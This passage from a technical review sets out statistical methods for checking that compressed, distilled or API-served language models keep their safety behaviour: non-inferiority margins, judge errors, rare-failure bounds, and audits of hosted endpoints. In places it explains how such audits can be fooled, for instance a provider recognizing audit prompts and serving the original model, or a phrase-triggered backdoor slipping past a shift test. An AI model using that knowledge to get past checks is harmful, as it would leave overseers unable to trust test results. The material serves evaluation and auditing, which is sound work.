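Non-inferiority is the right test for refusals of harmful requests, because it allows the compressed model to refuse more of them than the original does. A second non-inferiority test can check whether refusals of harmless prompts have increased by more than a separate margin. The same approach works for truthfulness (the share of true answers must not fall by more than m) and for lying under pressure (the share of lies must not rise). An equivalence test is better when a change in either direction would be unwelcome, for example when researchers use a quantized model in place of the original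 in an experiment.

Statistical theory does not determine the margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes a common guideline from medicine that the margin should be at most half of the benefit that the standard treatment has reliably shown over a placebo. The closest thing to a placebo here is the same model before safety training. If safety training reliably raised the refusal rate by 76 points, the guideline would allow a margin of 38 points, which is far too large. The guideline ensures only that some of the benefit remains, and a safety measure should keep more than that.

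A better way to start choosing a margin is to calculate how many additional harmful answers it permits. If users send 100,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of two points allows up to 2,000 more harmful answers a month. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the answers contain insults or instructions for a weapon. The reference model's rate matters too. If it answers 1% of harmful requests, a compressed model that answers nearly 3% would still be within the margin.

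### How many prompts a test needs

A non-inferiority test passes if the measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below m. Suppose there is no true loss. By chance alone, the measured loss will exceed 0.842 standard errors in 20% of samples. For the model to pass in the other 80%, m has to be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Substituting √(d/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives:

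n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

For d = 0.12, the median discordance in Singh's collection, and m = 0.02, this gives 1,855 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

The formula can also be solved for the margin. With 320 harmful prompts and a discordance of 5%, the smallest margin a developer can expect to certify is 2.487 × √(0.05/320), or about 3.1 percentage points. A compressed model can still pass with a smaller margin, but is less likely to. With a margin of two points, a model with exactly the same true refusal rate as the original would fail more than half the time.

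Singh presents this formula as the requirement for an equivalence test with an 80% chance of passing. In the appendix, Singh explains why 1.645 is right for the 5% error risk but doesn't adjust the 0.842, which is too small for an equivalence test. If the true difference is zero, a sample can fail by showing too large a loss (20% of the time) or too large a gain (another 20%), so the chance of passing is only 60%. For this case, Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, splits the 20% between the two sides, which replaces 0.842 with 1.282 and raises the requirement from 1,855 to about 2,570. Singh's figures are correct for a non-inferiority test.

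| Discordance | Margin | Prompts for non-inferiority | Prompts for equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3 points | 344 | 476 |
| 5% | 2 points | 773 | 1,071 |
| 5% | 1 point | 3,092 | 4,282 |
| 12% | 3 points | 825 | 1,142 |
| 12% | 2 points | 1,855 | 2,570 |
| 12% | 1 point | 7,420 | 10,277 |

All of these numbers are for a compressed model whose true safety rate has not changed. According to *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority, planners of medical trials usually make the same assumption, and they need far fewer participants if the new treatment is slightly better. With a discordance of 12% and a margin of two points, a compressed model whose true rate has fallen by one point needs about 7,400 prompts, because only one point of the margin is left. If the rate has risen by one point, about 825 are enough.

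The difficulty of the prompts affects the required sample size only through discordance, the share of prompts whose label changes under compression. In Singh's data, a two-point margin requires 2,164 questions on the broad exam MMLU but 749 on GPQA, a harder test, because compression changes fewer of GPQA's labels. Singh reports no figures for refusals, so a developer should measure their discordance in a small pilot.

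Kübler and colleagues suggest removing prompts whose labels are unlikely to change, which cut one benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the informative items. This saves time but makes the same margin stricter. If a developer discards half the prompts and none of them would have changed label, a loss of two percentage points on the full set becomes four on the remaining half, so the margin has to double as well.

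### What published claims of equivalence contain

Singh audited claims of equivalence from method papers, model descriptions and software documentation, dropping one of the original 17 because it did not appear in its source as quoted. None of the remaining 16 stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited the measured result, which can't serve as its own standard. None of the 16 sources published item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so outsiders can't fill in the two-by-two table.

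Test size was much less of a problem. Five claims were reported with too little information to assess, but ten of the other eleven rested on tests with enough items for a two-point margin. Those ten tests would still have enough items under the corrected formula, at the typical discordance Singh assigned to them, because each could detect a difference half as large as the margin.

The exception is the original GPTQ paper, which used 1,838 items. Its discordance is unknown, but Singh estimated from comparable cases that it needed between 1,364 and 4,328 items, so it may or may not have had enough. A true equivalence test raises the lower figure to about 1,890, which means the paper had too few items across the whole range. A test of that size would have had a poor chance of showing that GPTQ lowers accuracy by no more than two points, but this doesn't mean that GPTQ lowers it by more.

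In Singh's collection, the median discordance was about five times the median change in accuracy (12.0% compared with 2.2 points). Singh's comparison of 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions, mentioned earlier for one model, covered four models and two benchmarks. Singh quantized each model five times with each method, using a new sample of calibration text each time and giving both methods the same sample. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, AWQ was 4.7 points ahead with one sample and 1.8 points behind with another.

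A test result therefore applies only to the file tested. If a developer certifies a GPTQ version of a model and later makes another with the same settings but new calibration text, the second version needs its own test. Singh measured accuracy, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with refusals, but it would be rash to assume that refusals are more stable.

### Judge errors can help a model pass

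Random labeling errors make it easier to claim success in a non-inferiority test, because they make a real difference harder to find. Researchers tend to think such errors keep claims modest, as they do in an ordinary test for a difference. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives an extreme case in which an assessor who doesn't know which patient received which treatment can still make a worse treatment look acceptable by giving every patient a similar score.

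Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula behind this. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. Then:

measured refusal rate = J × true refusal rate + (1 − specificity)

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

If the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both models, the last term cancels and the measured loss is J times the true loss. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6. A true drop from 90% to 87% then appears as a drop of 1.8 points, from 84.0% to 82.2%, and with enough prompts it will pass a two-point test. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage toward zero in medical data. Multiplying the margin by J corrects for this. In this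 example the margin for the measured rates becomes 1.2 points, and testing against it takes 2.8 times as many prompts at the same discordance.

Random errors can also make the test harder to pass, because they create disagreements between the two models' labels, which widen the interval. If a judge independently mislabels 5% of each model's replies, two models with identical true labels will have a discordance of 9.5%. In a small test, this may be enough to make the model fail. In a large test, the interval is narrow anyway, so the shrinkage of the measured difference matters more.

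Judge errors that differ between the models are worse, because they can make the measured drop either larger or smaller than the true one. Suppose the true refusal rate falls from 90% to 80% after compression. The judge recognizes 95% of refusals from both models, but it also labels 10% of the reference model's other replies as refusals. The compressed model often writes gibberish, and the judge labels 40% of its other replies as refusals. The measured rates are then 86.5% and 84.0%, a drop of 2.5 points instead of the true ten.

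Human labels can correct for this if they cover both models. Labels for only one model can mislead, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. When J differs this much, applying a single correction to both models can put the wrong one ahead with high confidence, as happened in one of his comparisons. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference. A model and its 8-bit copy are probably much more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a heavily compressed copy may not be.

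Good corrections require many human labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labeled replies give an interval ten points wide for a single rate. An interval two points wide would take about 25 times as many, or 5,000. Another check requires fewer labels: people read only the replies on which the judge found a disagreement, which is 32 replies in the example of 320 prompts, and a random sample of the rest. They should read the sample because the judge may have labeled a lost refusal as a refusal.

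Kadadekar's two judge models agreed on 89.9% of replies. With only two possible labels, one judge must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must average at least 5%. Error rates that high are too large to ignore when the margin is two points.

The rule for extracting answers, which greatly affected accuracy in Singh's earlier example, has to stay fixed too. On 200 math problems, changing the rule altered 45.5% of an unquantized model's labels, while quantizing the same model altered 28.7% on average.

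### Testing many versions at once

If a model's true loss equals the margin, a non-inferiority test will wrongly approve it 5% of the time. That risk is tolerable for one version, but Kadadekar tested 45 compressed versions. If all of them had a true loss right at the margin, the chance of approving at least one would be about 90%, assuming independent results. Someone who then releases the version with the best score is quite likely to pick one that scored well by chance.

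One remedy is to divide the 5% risk of a wrong approval by the number of versions. With 45 versions, a discordance of 12% and a two-point margin, each version would need about 4,570 prompts instead of 1,855. It usually takes less testing to screen all the versions on one set of prompts, choose a candidate, and test that one on new prompts. The tester should fix the number of new prompts in advance, because adding more until the test passes also raises the risk of a wrong approval.

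When one version must pass every one of several tests, for example on harmful requests, harmless requests and truthfulness, no correction for multiple tests is needed. A version that has fallen by more than the margin on any one test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. However, requiring every pass makes good versions fail more often. With ten independent tests, each with an 80% chance of passing, a version with no losses passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires a little over twice as many prompts per test.

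Pooling all prompts into one rate can hide a loss concentrated in one group. In the GPTQ version of Qwen-2.5-7B described earlier, the rate of safe replies fell by 0.1 points in English and 9.1 points in Arabic. In a test set with nine English prompts for every Arabic one, the pooled rate would fall by 1.0 point, which is within a two-point margin. Any language or type of harm that matters separately therefore needs its own test and sample.

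### Failures too rare to count

For the most dangerous requests, even a margin of one percentage point is too wide, and the sample-size formula is unreliable when only a handful of labels change. A tester can instead bound the failure rate itself. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which is 0.1% for zero failures in 3,000 trials. With one failure the bound is 0.16%, and with two it is 0.21%.

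The method can also put an upper bound on the rate of flips, which are prompts that the reference model refuses and the compressed model does not. If a test of 320 prompts finds no flips, the tester can be 95% confident that the flip rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.94%.

These bounds are still loose for a widely used model. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million harmful requests produce 1,000 harmful answers. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The test is also a weak comparison with the reference model. If neither model fails in 3,000 trials, the compressed model's true failure rate could still be 0.05% and the reference model's 0.0005%. The test has almost no chance of revealing this hundredfold increase.

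The trials must also be independent. Thirty replies to each of 100 prompts make 3,000 replies, but they provide little evidence about how the model would respond to a new prompt. Paraphrases have the same weakness. If each request appears in 25 wordings and the results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, 7,725 prompts provide about as much information as 594 unrelated ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by estimating each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, even when it is far too small to show up in ordinary sampling. One way is to calculate the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text, which takes a single run. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. They found that the negative logarithm of this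 highest probability falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 for the riskiest in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

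Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 34% of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were too low.

In a related approach, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk of a harmful output and uses the distribution of these risks to predict the probability that at least one of n new prompts will exceed a given risk level. Predictions made from 30% of 7,725 prompts were reliable for the other 70%. The prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so if paraphrases of the same request were in both parts, the task was easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

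A developer could run such a forecast on both the reference model and the compressed one. Its estimates can be off by a factor of ten, and sometimes more, so it couldn't certify a small margin. But it could reveal that compression has made the worst prompts a thousand times more likely to elicit a harmful answer, even if neither model has yet given one in testing.

### Random prompts and chosen ones

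Every number above depends on the test prompts being a random sample of the prompts the result is meant to cover, which benchmarks rarely are. Kübler and colleagues note that the examples may be hand-picked, although the statistics treat them as random draws. A certificate from a benchmark of blunt English requests covers only requests of that kind. A random sample of real user traffic would be better for estimating everyday harm, but it may contain very few dangerous requests, so the tester would have to find and oversample them.

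An adversary chooses prompts deliberately rather than at random, and usually needs only one success. In the earlier example, 3,000 trials without a failure gave a bound of 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1%, an attacker who draws 3,000 prompts from the same source has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An attacker who learns from each attempt will need fewer prompts. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to adversaries who don't adapt, and assume that test and real prompts come from the same distribution.

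A tester can still use a margin when measuring resistance to attackers by treating each harmful goal, rather than each prompt, as a trial. The tester runs the same automated attack on both models, with the same number of attempts per goal, and records in the two-by-two table which goals the attack achieved against each model. The non-inferiority test then checks whether the share of goals resisted is lower for the compressed model by less than the margin, if it is lower at all. The attack has to run separately against each model, because prompts tuned to break the reference model may miss weaknesses that compression has introduced. The result holds only for goals like those on the list and for that attack with that many attempts, so a new attack method requires a new test.

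## Testing whether two models' outputs follow the same distribution

People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't inspect its weights and can only send prompts and read the replies. If they also have the reference model, or replies saved from it, they can test whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. The test is for any difference in the text, so it doesn't require a judge or a definition of refusal.

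The hypothesis is that, for every prompt in a chosen set, both models give each possible reply the same probability. Counting how often each reply occurs won't work, because there are so many possible replies that a small sample may not contain the same one twice. Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, for example, allows about 10^255 replies of 50 tokens.

### Measuring distance by comparing replies

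Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solve this problem by counting partial matches. They define the similarity of two replies to the same prompt as the number of positions where both have the same token. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity between two reference replies) + (average similarity between two served replies) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference reply and a served reply)

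If the models are the same, the three averages differ only by chance and the MMD is close to zero. With several prompts, the tester averages the MMD over them.

Suppose a tester sends one prompt four times to each model, and each word is one token.

| Reply | Reference model | Served model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I cannot help" | 3 times | once |
| "I can help" | once | 3 times |

Identical replies have a similarity of 3 and different ones a similarity of 2. The reference model's four replies form six pairs, three identical and three different, so their average similarity is 2.5. The served model's average is also 2.5. Of the 16 pairs with one reply from each model, six are identical and ten are different, for an average of 2.375. The MMD is therefore 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 2.375 = 0.25.

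A permutation test shows whether chance could easily produce such a value. The tester pools the eight replies, divides them into two groups of four in every possible way, and computes the MMD each time. Of the 70 divisions, 34 give 0.25 or more, so the p-value is 0.49. If the reference model had refused all four times and the served model had never refused, the MMD would be 2, which only two of the 70 divisions reach (p = 0.03). With 40 replies from each model in the original three-to-one proportions, the p-value would be below 0.001. For larger samples, the tester tries only a random selection of divisions.

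This measure of similarity doesn't account for meaning. Replacing "help" with "assist" counts as much as replacing "cannot" with "can", and adding "Sorry" at the start shifts every word, so two otherwise identical responses may not match at any position. The MMD can be zero for models that never give the same response. Suppose one model writes "dangerous, stop" or "safe, continue" with equal probability, and the other writes "dangerous, continue" or "safe, stop" with equal probability. Each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero, although the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can miss differences, but they chose it because measures that would detect any difference given enough data can perform poorly on small samples.

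The test was evaluated on 25 Wikipedia passages, with an average of ten continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. Its median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

### What audits of commercial services found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies. Each endpoint served one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

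A failed test doesn't reveal why the outputs differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes how hosted copies of the same open model can differ in quantization, safety filters and other settings. The outputs of Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo's were. They also seemed less varied than the original's, which could be due to different sampling settings or different weights.

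Passing the test doesn't prove that an endpoint runs the model at full precision either. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, even though the company had disclosed that it used quantization. That disclosure may have concerned other endpoints. Liang is a co-founder of Together, as the paper states. Results also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' copy of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and general instructions.

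A later audit, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), applied the same test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models and found an even sharper split between kinds of prompts. At all three, Gemini-2.5-flash passed on competition math problems and failed on two sets of harmful requests. Despite passing on math, the resold model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own interface. Its replies to harmful requests were less harmful than the official model's, so a researcher who tested safety through a reseller would have underestimated the official model's risk.

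Zhang and colleagues checked the test on endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of the endpoints that served the claimed model and missed 18.67% of substitutions. The substitutions replaced the whole model with a different one, which usually changes the replies much more than compression does.

### Missed quantization and false alarms

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used the MMD test to detect 8-bit quantization. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it flags an unchanged model. At a power of 0.2, the original passes 95% of the time and the 8-bit version passes 80% of the time, so a pass is almost no evidence of which version a company is serving. The test worked better for larger models but lost its power when only 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit version.

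Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the test had high power against every kind of quantization they tried except 16-bit. Both studies used 25 Wikipedia passages and 50-token replies. Gao and colleagues averaged their results over several models, which could hide poor results for some of them. Cai and colleagues estimated p-values with permutations, which can reduce power. Whatever explains the difference, a tester should measure the power for the specific model and bit width before relying on a passing result.

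Other ways of using the text did no better. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models, but the classifiers could not tell the 8-bit models' replies from those of the original models. Their accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These tests can also raise false alarms. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services under greedy decoding, the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. Even in controlled tests, changing the graphics processor or serving program shifted the token probabilities. A company can therefore fail a strict test while serving the right weights. A test can also miss a substituted model if the company recognizes audit prompts and answers them with the original.

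Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which weights and software a server is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced throughput by less than 3%. The method requires the provider's cooperation, and the certificate identifies the model but does not show how it behaves.

### Using token probabilities

Some interfaces also return log probabilities for the few most likely tokens, which contain much more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" several times, requesting one token each time. The test averages each token's log probability, measures how far these averages have moved since an earlier set of requests, and applies a permutation test.

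They compared this method with the MMD test on 290 slightly altered versions of five models. Their method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the MMD test. At the prices they assumed, checking a service every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with the MMD test. The alterations were fine-tuning, pruning and random noise, so the comparison doesn't measure how well either method detects quantization.

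Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the companies they asked confirmed a change. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. Also, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

The near-ties that make exact comparisons unreliable can also make a text-only test more sensitive. If two tokens tie for first place, a service running at temperature 0 sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so only one token appears. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that produce these ties and resend them regularly. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed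 that in one case the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a 14-billion-weight model.

When the weights are public, an auditor can calculate token probabilities even if the service returns only text. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run each returned reply through their own copy of the model and measure how surprising it is. A token with probability p has a surprisal of −log p. For a whole reply, the score is:

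z = (total surprisal − expected total surprisal) / standard deviation

If a model chooses each of ten tokens from two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, it should pick the unlikely option once on average. A reply with one unlikely pick therefore gets a score of z = 0, while a reply with four gets z = 3.2. API-TAIL first adjusts the assumed temperature to fit the whole batch of replies, so that an unusual temperature setting doesn't make every reply look suspicious. It then counts the replies with a score above 3.

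Mei and colleagues set the threshold for this count by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations per test setting, with different temperatures, repetition penalties and weight precisions. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and a short check, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Accepting the same range of configurations left an adapted MMD test unable to detect anything in the two settings where they compared the two tests.

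API-TAIL's acceptable configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the audit may pass a compressed model by design. With short replies, it flagged endpoints that served 4-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework in which the provider supplies evidence about its computations, counts 8-bit weights as a violation when the provider is supposed to use 16 bits. An endpoint that serves 8-bit weights could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second, with each result correct by that audit's own criteria.

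How well an audit detects quantization depends heavily on its prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared a very small Qwen model at 16 bits with its 4-bit version. On a prompt that allowed many different answers, the test flagged 42% of the 4-bit replies. On a more predictable prompt, it flagged only 6%, barely above the false-positive rate of about 5%. With the first prompt, about 72 queries would be enough to detect a service that used the 4-bit version for one request in ten.

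### Harmless differences and dangerous ones

None of these tests measures how important a difference is. A developer who has quantized a model already knows that its output distribution has changed, and a sensitive enough test will detect the change given enough replies. The method based on log probabilities detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, but that result doesn't show whether the model's refusals changed. In the 2024 audit, the distance between two copies' outputs only moderately predicted how much their accuracy on programming problems differed, explaining 39% of the variation.

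Oversensitivity is arguably acceptable here, because a false alarm leads only to one more safety test, while a missed change could expose many users to a less safe model. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and colleagues. A cheap alarm that runs every hour could shorten such delays. But if every software update sets it off, the operator has to run the safety test after every update anyway, so the alarm helps only with unannounced changes.

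Missing a dangerous difference is the more serious failure. Like any average over prompts, the MMD can hide a difference confined to harmful requests, and if the tester sends only Wikipedia passages, collecting more replies will not reveal it. Ordinary user traffic may not help much either, because if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 250 contains no harmful prompts 78% of the time.

Changes to a model's weights are rarely so confined. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on computer code, and after only 42 training steps the MMD test detected the change on Wikipedia passages more than half the time. Rounding alters weights throughout the network, so it should also leave traces in ordinary text. But the size of those traces is a poor predictor of lost refusals, as the KV cache experiments with Mistral-7B showed.

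A tester concerned about safety should therefore run a separate test on harmful prompts. Even there, the MMD test would flag a difference if the served model had only started to phrase its refusals differently. To avoid this, the tester has to score each reply by its behavior, such as whether it refuses, which again requires a judge.

### Watching one behavior as the evidence comes in

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) developed a behavioral shift test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* that compares the scores of two models' replies instead of their wording. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The test then checks whether the two models' scores follow the same distribution, and it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

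Ordinary tests don't allow such early stopping, because each new check of the data is another chance for a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test at the 5% level, repeated after every observation, raised alarms on 75% and 67% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

Richter and colleagues avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the models differ. After each prompt:

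new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the scores of the reference model's reply and the served model's reply, and ε is the tolerance, not the ε used in proofs of equivalence. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to tell the models apart. If the models differ by no more than ε, the bettor can't expect to profit. The probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however long the test runs, so raising the alarm at 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

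Suppose every reply is either toxic or harmless, and φ is −0.2 for toxic replies and 0.2 for harmless ones. With no tolerance, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4 when only the served model's reply is toxic, by 0.6 when only the reference model's is, and by 1 when both have the same label. If only the served model's reply is toxic on 15% of prompts, and only the reference model's is on 5%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 120 prompts. If φ must stay between −0.2 and 0.2, a tolerance of 0.02 allows the toxic rate to rise by five percentage points. The true rise is ten points, so the test still detects it, but needs about 600 prompts.

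Richter and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts per run, the test detected almost 80% of the Llama versions even when they were closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for the more altered versions. Richter and colleagues say the test typically needs hundreds of prompts. When they compared each original with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

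These versions had deliberately damaged safety training, so the results don't show how many prompts the test would need for a quantized model. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance by measuring how much Llama 3's own toxicity scores changed under different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had fine-tuned on tasks such as translation and classification. A developer could set the tolerance for a compressed model in the same way.

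If the alarm never sounds, that doesn't prove the change is within the tolerance, just as a non-significant p-value doesn't prove that refusal behavior was preserved. The alarm can also sound because the served model has become less toxic. The result depends on the scoring program too, and Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a good way to score deception.

They also warn that the test isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase activates. A tester who suspects such a change needs to choose new prompts based on earlier replies. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a framework that controls false alarms even when prompts are chosen this way, but the tester still has to find prompts on which the models differ.

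## Distilled models and the question of what to compare them with

A quantized or pruned model is made from one original, so the reference model is obvious. A distilled model usually has two possible reference models, because developers often take a small model that already has safety training and train it further on a larger teacher's outputs. A tester could compare the result with the teacher or with the small model before distillation.

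### Why tracking weight differences gives little

Differential verification pairs each neuron with a counterpart in the other network, but a student's neurons may not match its teacher's, even when the two networks have the same shape.

Suppose a teacher has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons with values x and 5x. Its output is 2 times the first neuron plus 3 times the second, or 17x. The student has the same neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it also computes 17x. A verifier that pairs neurons by position finds hidden differences of up to 4. If it tracks only ranges, it can only show that the output difference is between −13 and 13, although the true difference is zero.

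Reordering the neurons would solve the problem in this example, but it wouldn't help if the student had learned another way of computing its answers. If the teacher is available only through a company's interface, outsiders don't have its weights to compare.

The student's weights before distillation correspond to its weights afterward, so a verifier could in principle track the difference between the two versions. For language models, the bounds on how much the outputs change would be as loose as they are for quantization, and a tight bound would usually be false because distillation is meant to change the outputs. Testers therefore have to compare what the models write.

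### Three references and their verdicts

An experiment on multilingual safety shows how much the choice of reference matters. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on these replies and, in a second run, only on those that another model had classed as simple refusals. They then tested each student on the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, a separate multilingual benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher, o1-mini, gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these prompts.

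The table applies three possible rules to the measured rates. A student passes the first if its unsafe rate is at most two percentage points above the teacher's, the second if it is at most two points above the student's own rate before distillation, and the third if it is at most 10%. The margins and the 10% limit are illustrative, and a real decision would need a non-inferiority test.

| Student and training data | Before | After | Against teacher | Against earlier self | At most 10% |
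| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, all replies | 12.5% | 13.9% | fail | pass | fail |
| Llama-3-8B, simple refusals | 12.5% | 5.9% | fail | pass | pass |
| Qwen3-8B, all replies | 5.7% | 8.3% | fail | fail | pass |
| Qwen3-8B, simple refusals | 5.7% | 4.0% | pass | pass | pass |
| Gemma-2-2B, all replies | 5.0% | 21.6% | fail | fail | fail |
| Gemma-2-2B, simple refusals | 5.0% | 12.0% | fail | fail | fail |

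The three rules agree on only half of the students. A student should be compared with the model it will replace. If a company moves its users from the teacher to a cheaper student, those users lose any safety that the teacher had and the student lacks, so the teacher is the right reference. If the student replaces its own earlier version, the right reference is that earlier version.

Neither comparison can show that a student is safe enough to release. If the teacher had given unsafe replies to 20% of the prompts, the Gemma student at 21.6% would have passed the comparison with it, even though the student's unsafe rate had more than quadrupled. A student that started without any safety training could be safer than it was before distillation and still be dangerous. Only a fixed standard avoids both problems, so a developer should always include one.

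Close agreement with the teacher can even be a bad sign. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distillation disproportionately passes on a teacher's mistakes, and that the imbalance grows as training relies more on the teacher.

### Distillation that weakened refusals

Surprisingly, training on a safer model's refusals made students less safe. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the unsafe rate averaged 19.7% for Gemma and 8.6% for Qwen. Llama's small rise in unsafe rate was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.73), but it gave fewer safe replies and more invalid ones.

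A third of o1-mini's replies discuss a dangerous topic carefully instead of simply refusing, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the students' loss of safety to these replies. A student may learn from them to engage with such topics without learning where to stop. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, which supports this explanation, but Gemma still got worse, so other causes must also be involved. All three students also got worse at math, with Llama's score on grade-school problems falling from 70.4% to 62.6%. Removing the careful replies did not restore this ability, so the training seems to erase other things the models had learned.

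Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data contains nothing about safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They distilled with and without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Every test used the chat template, as a deployed model would. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

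| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled without template | Distilled with template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

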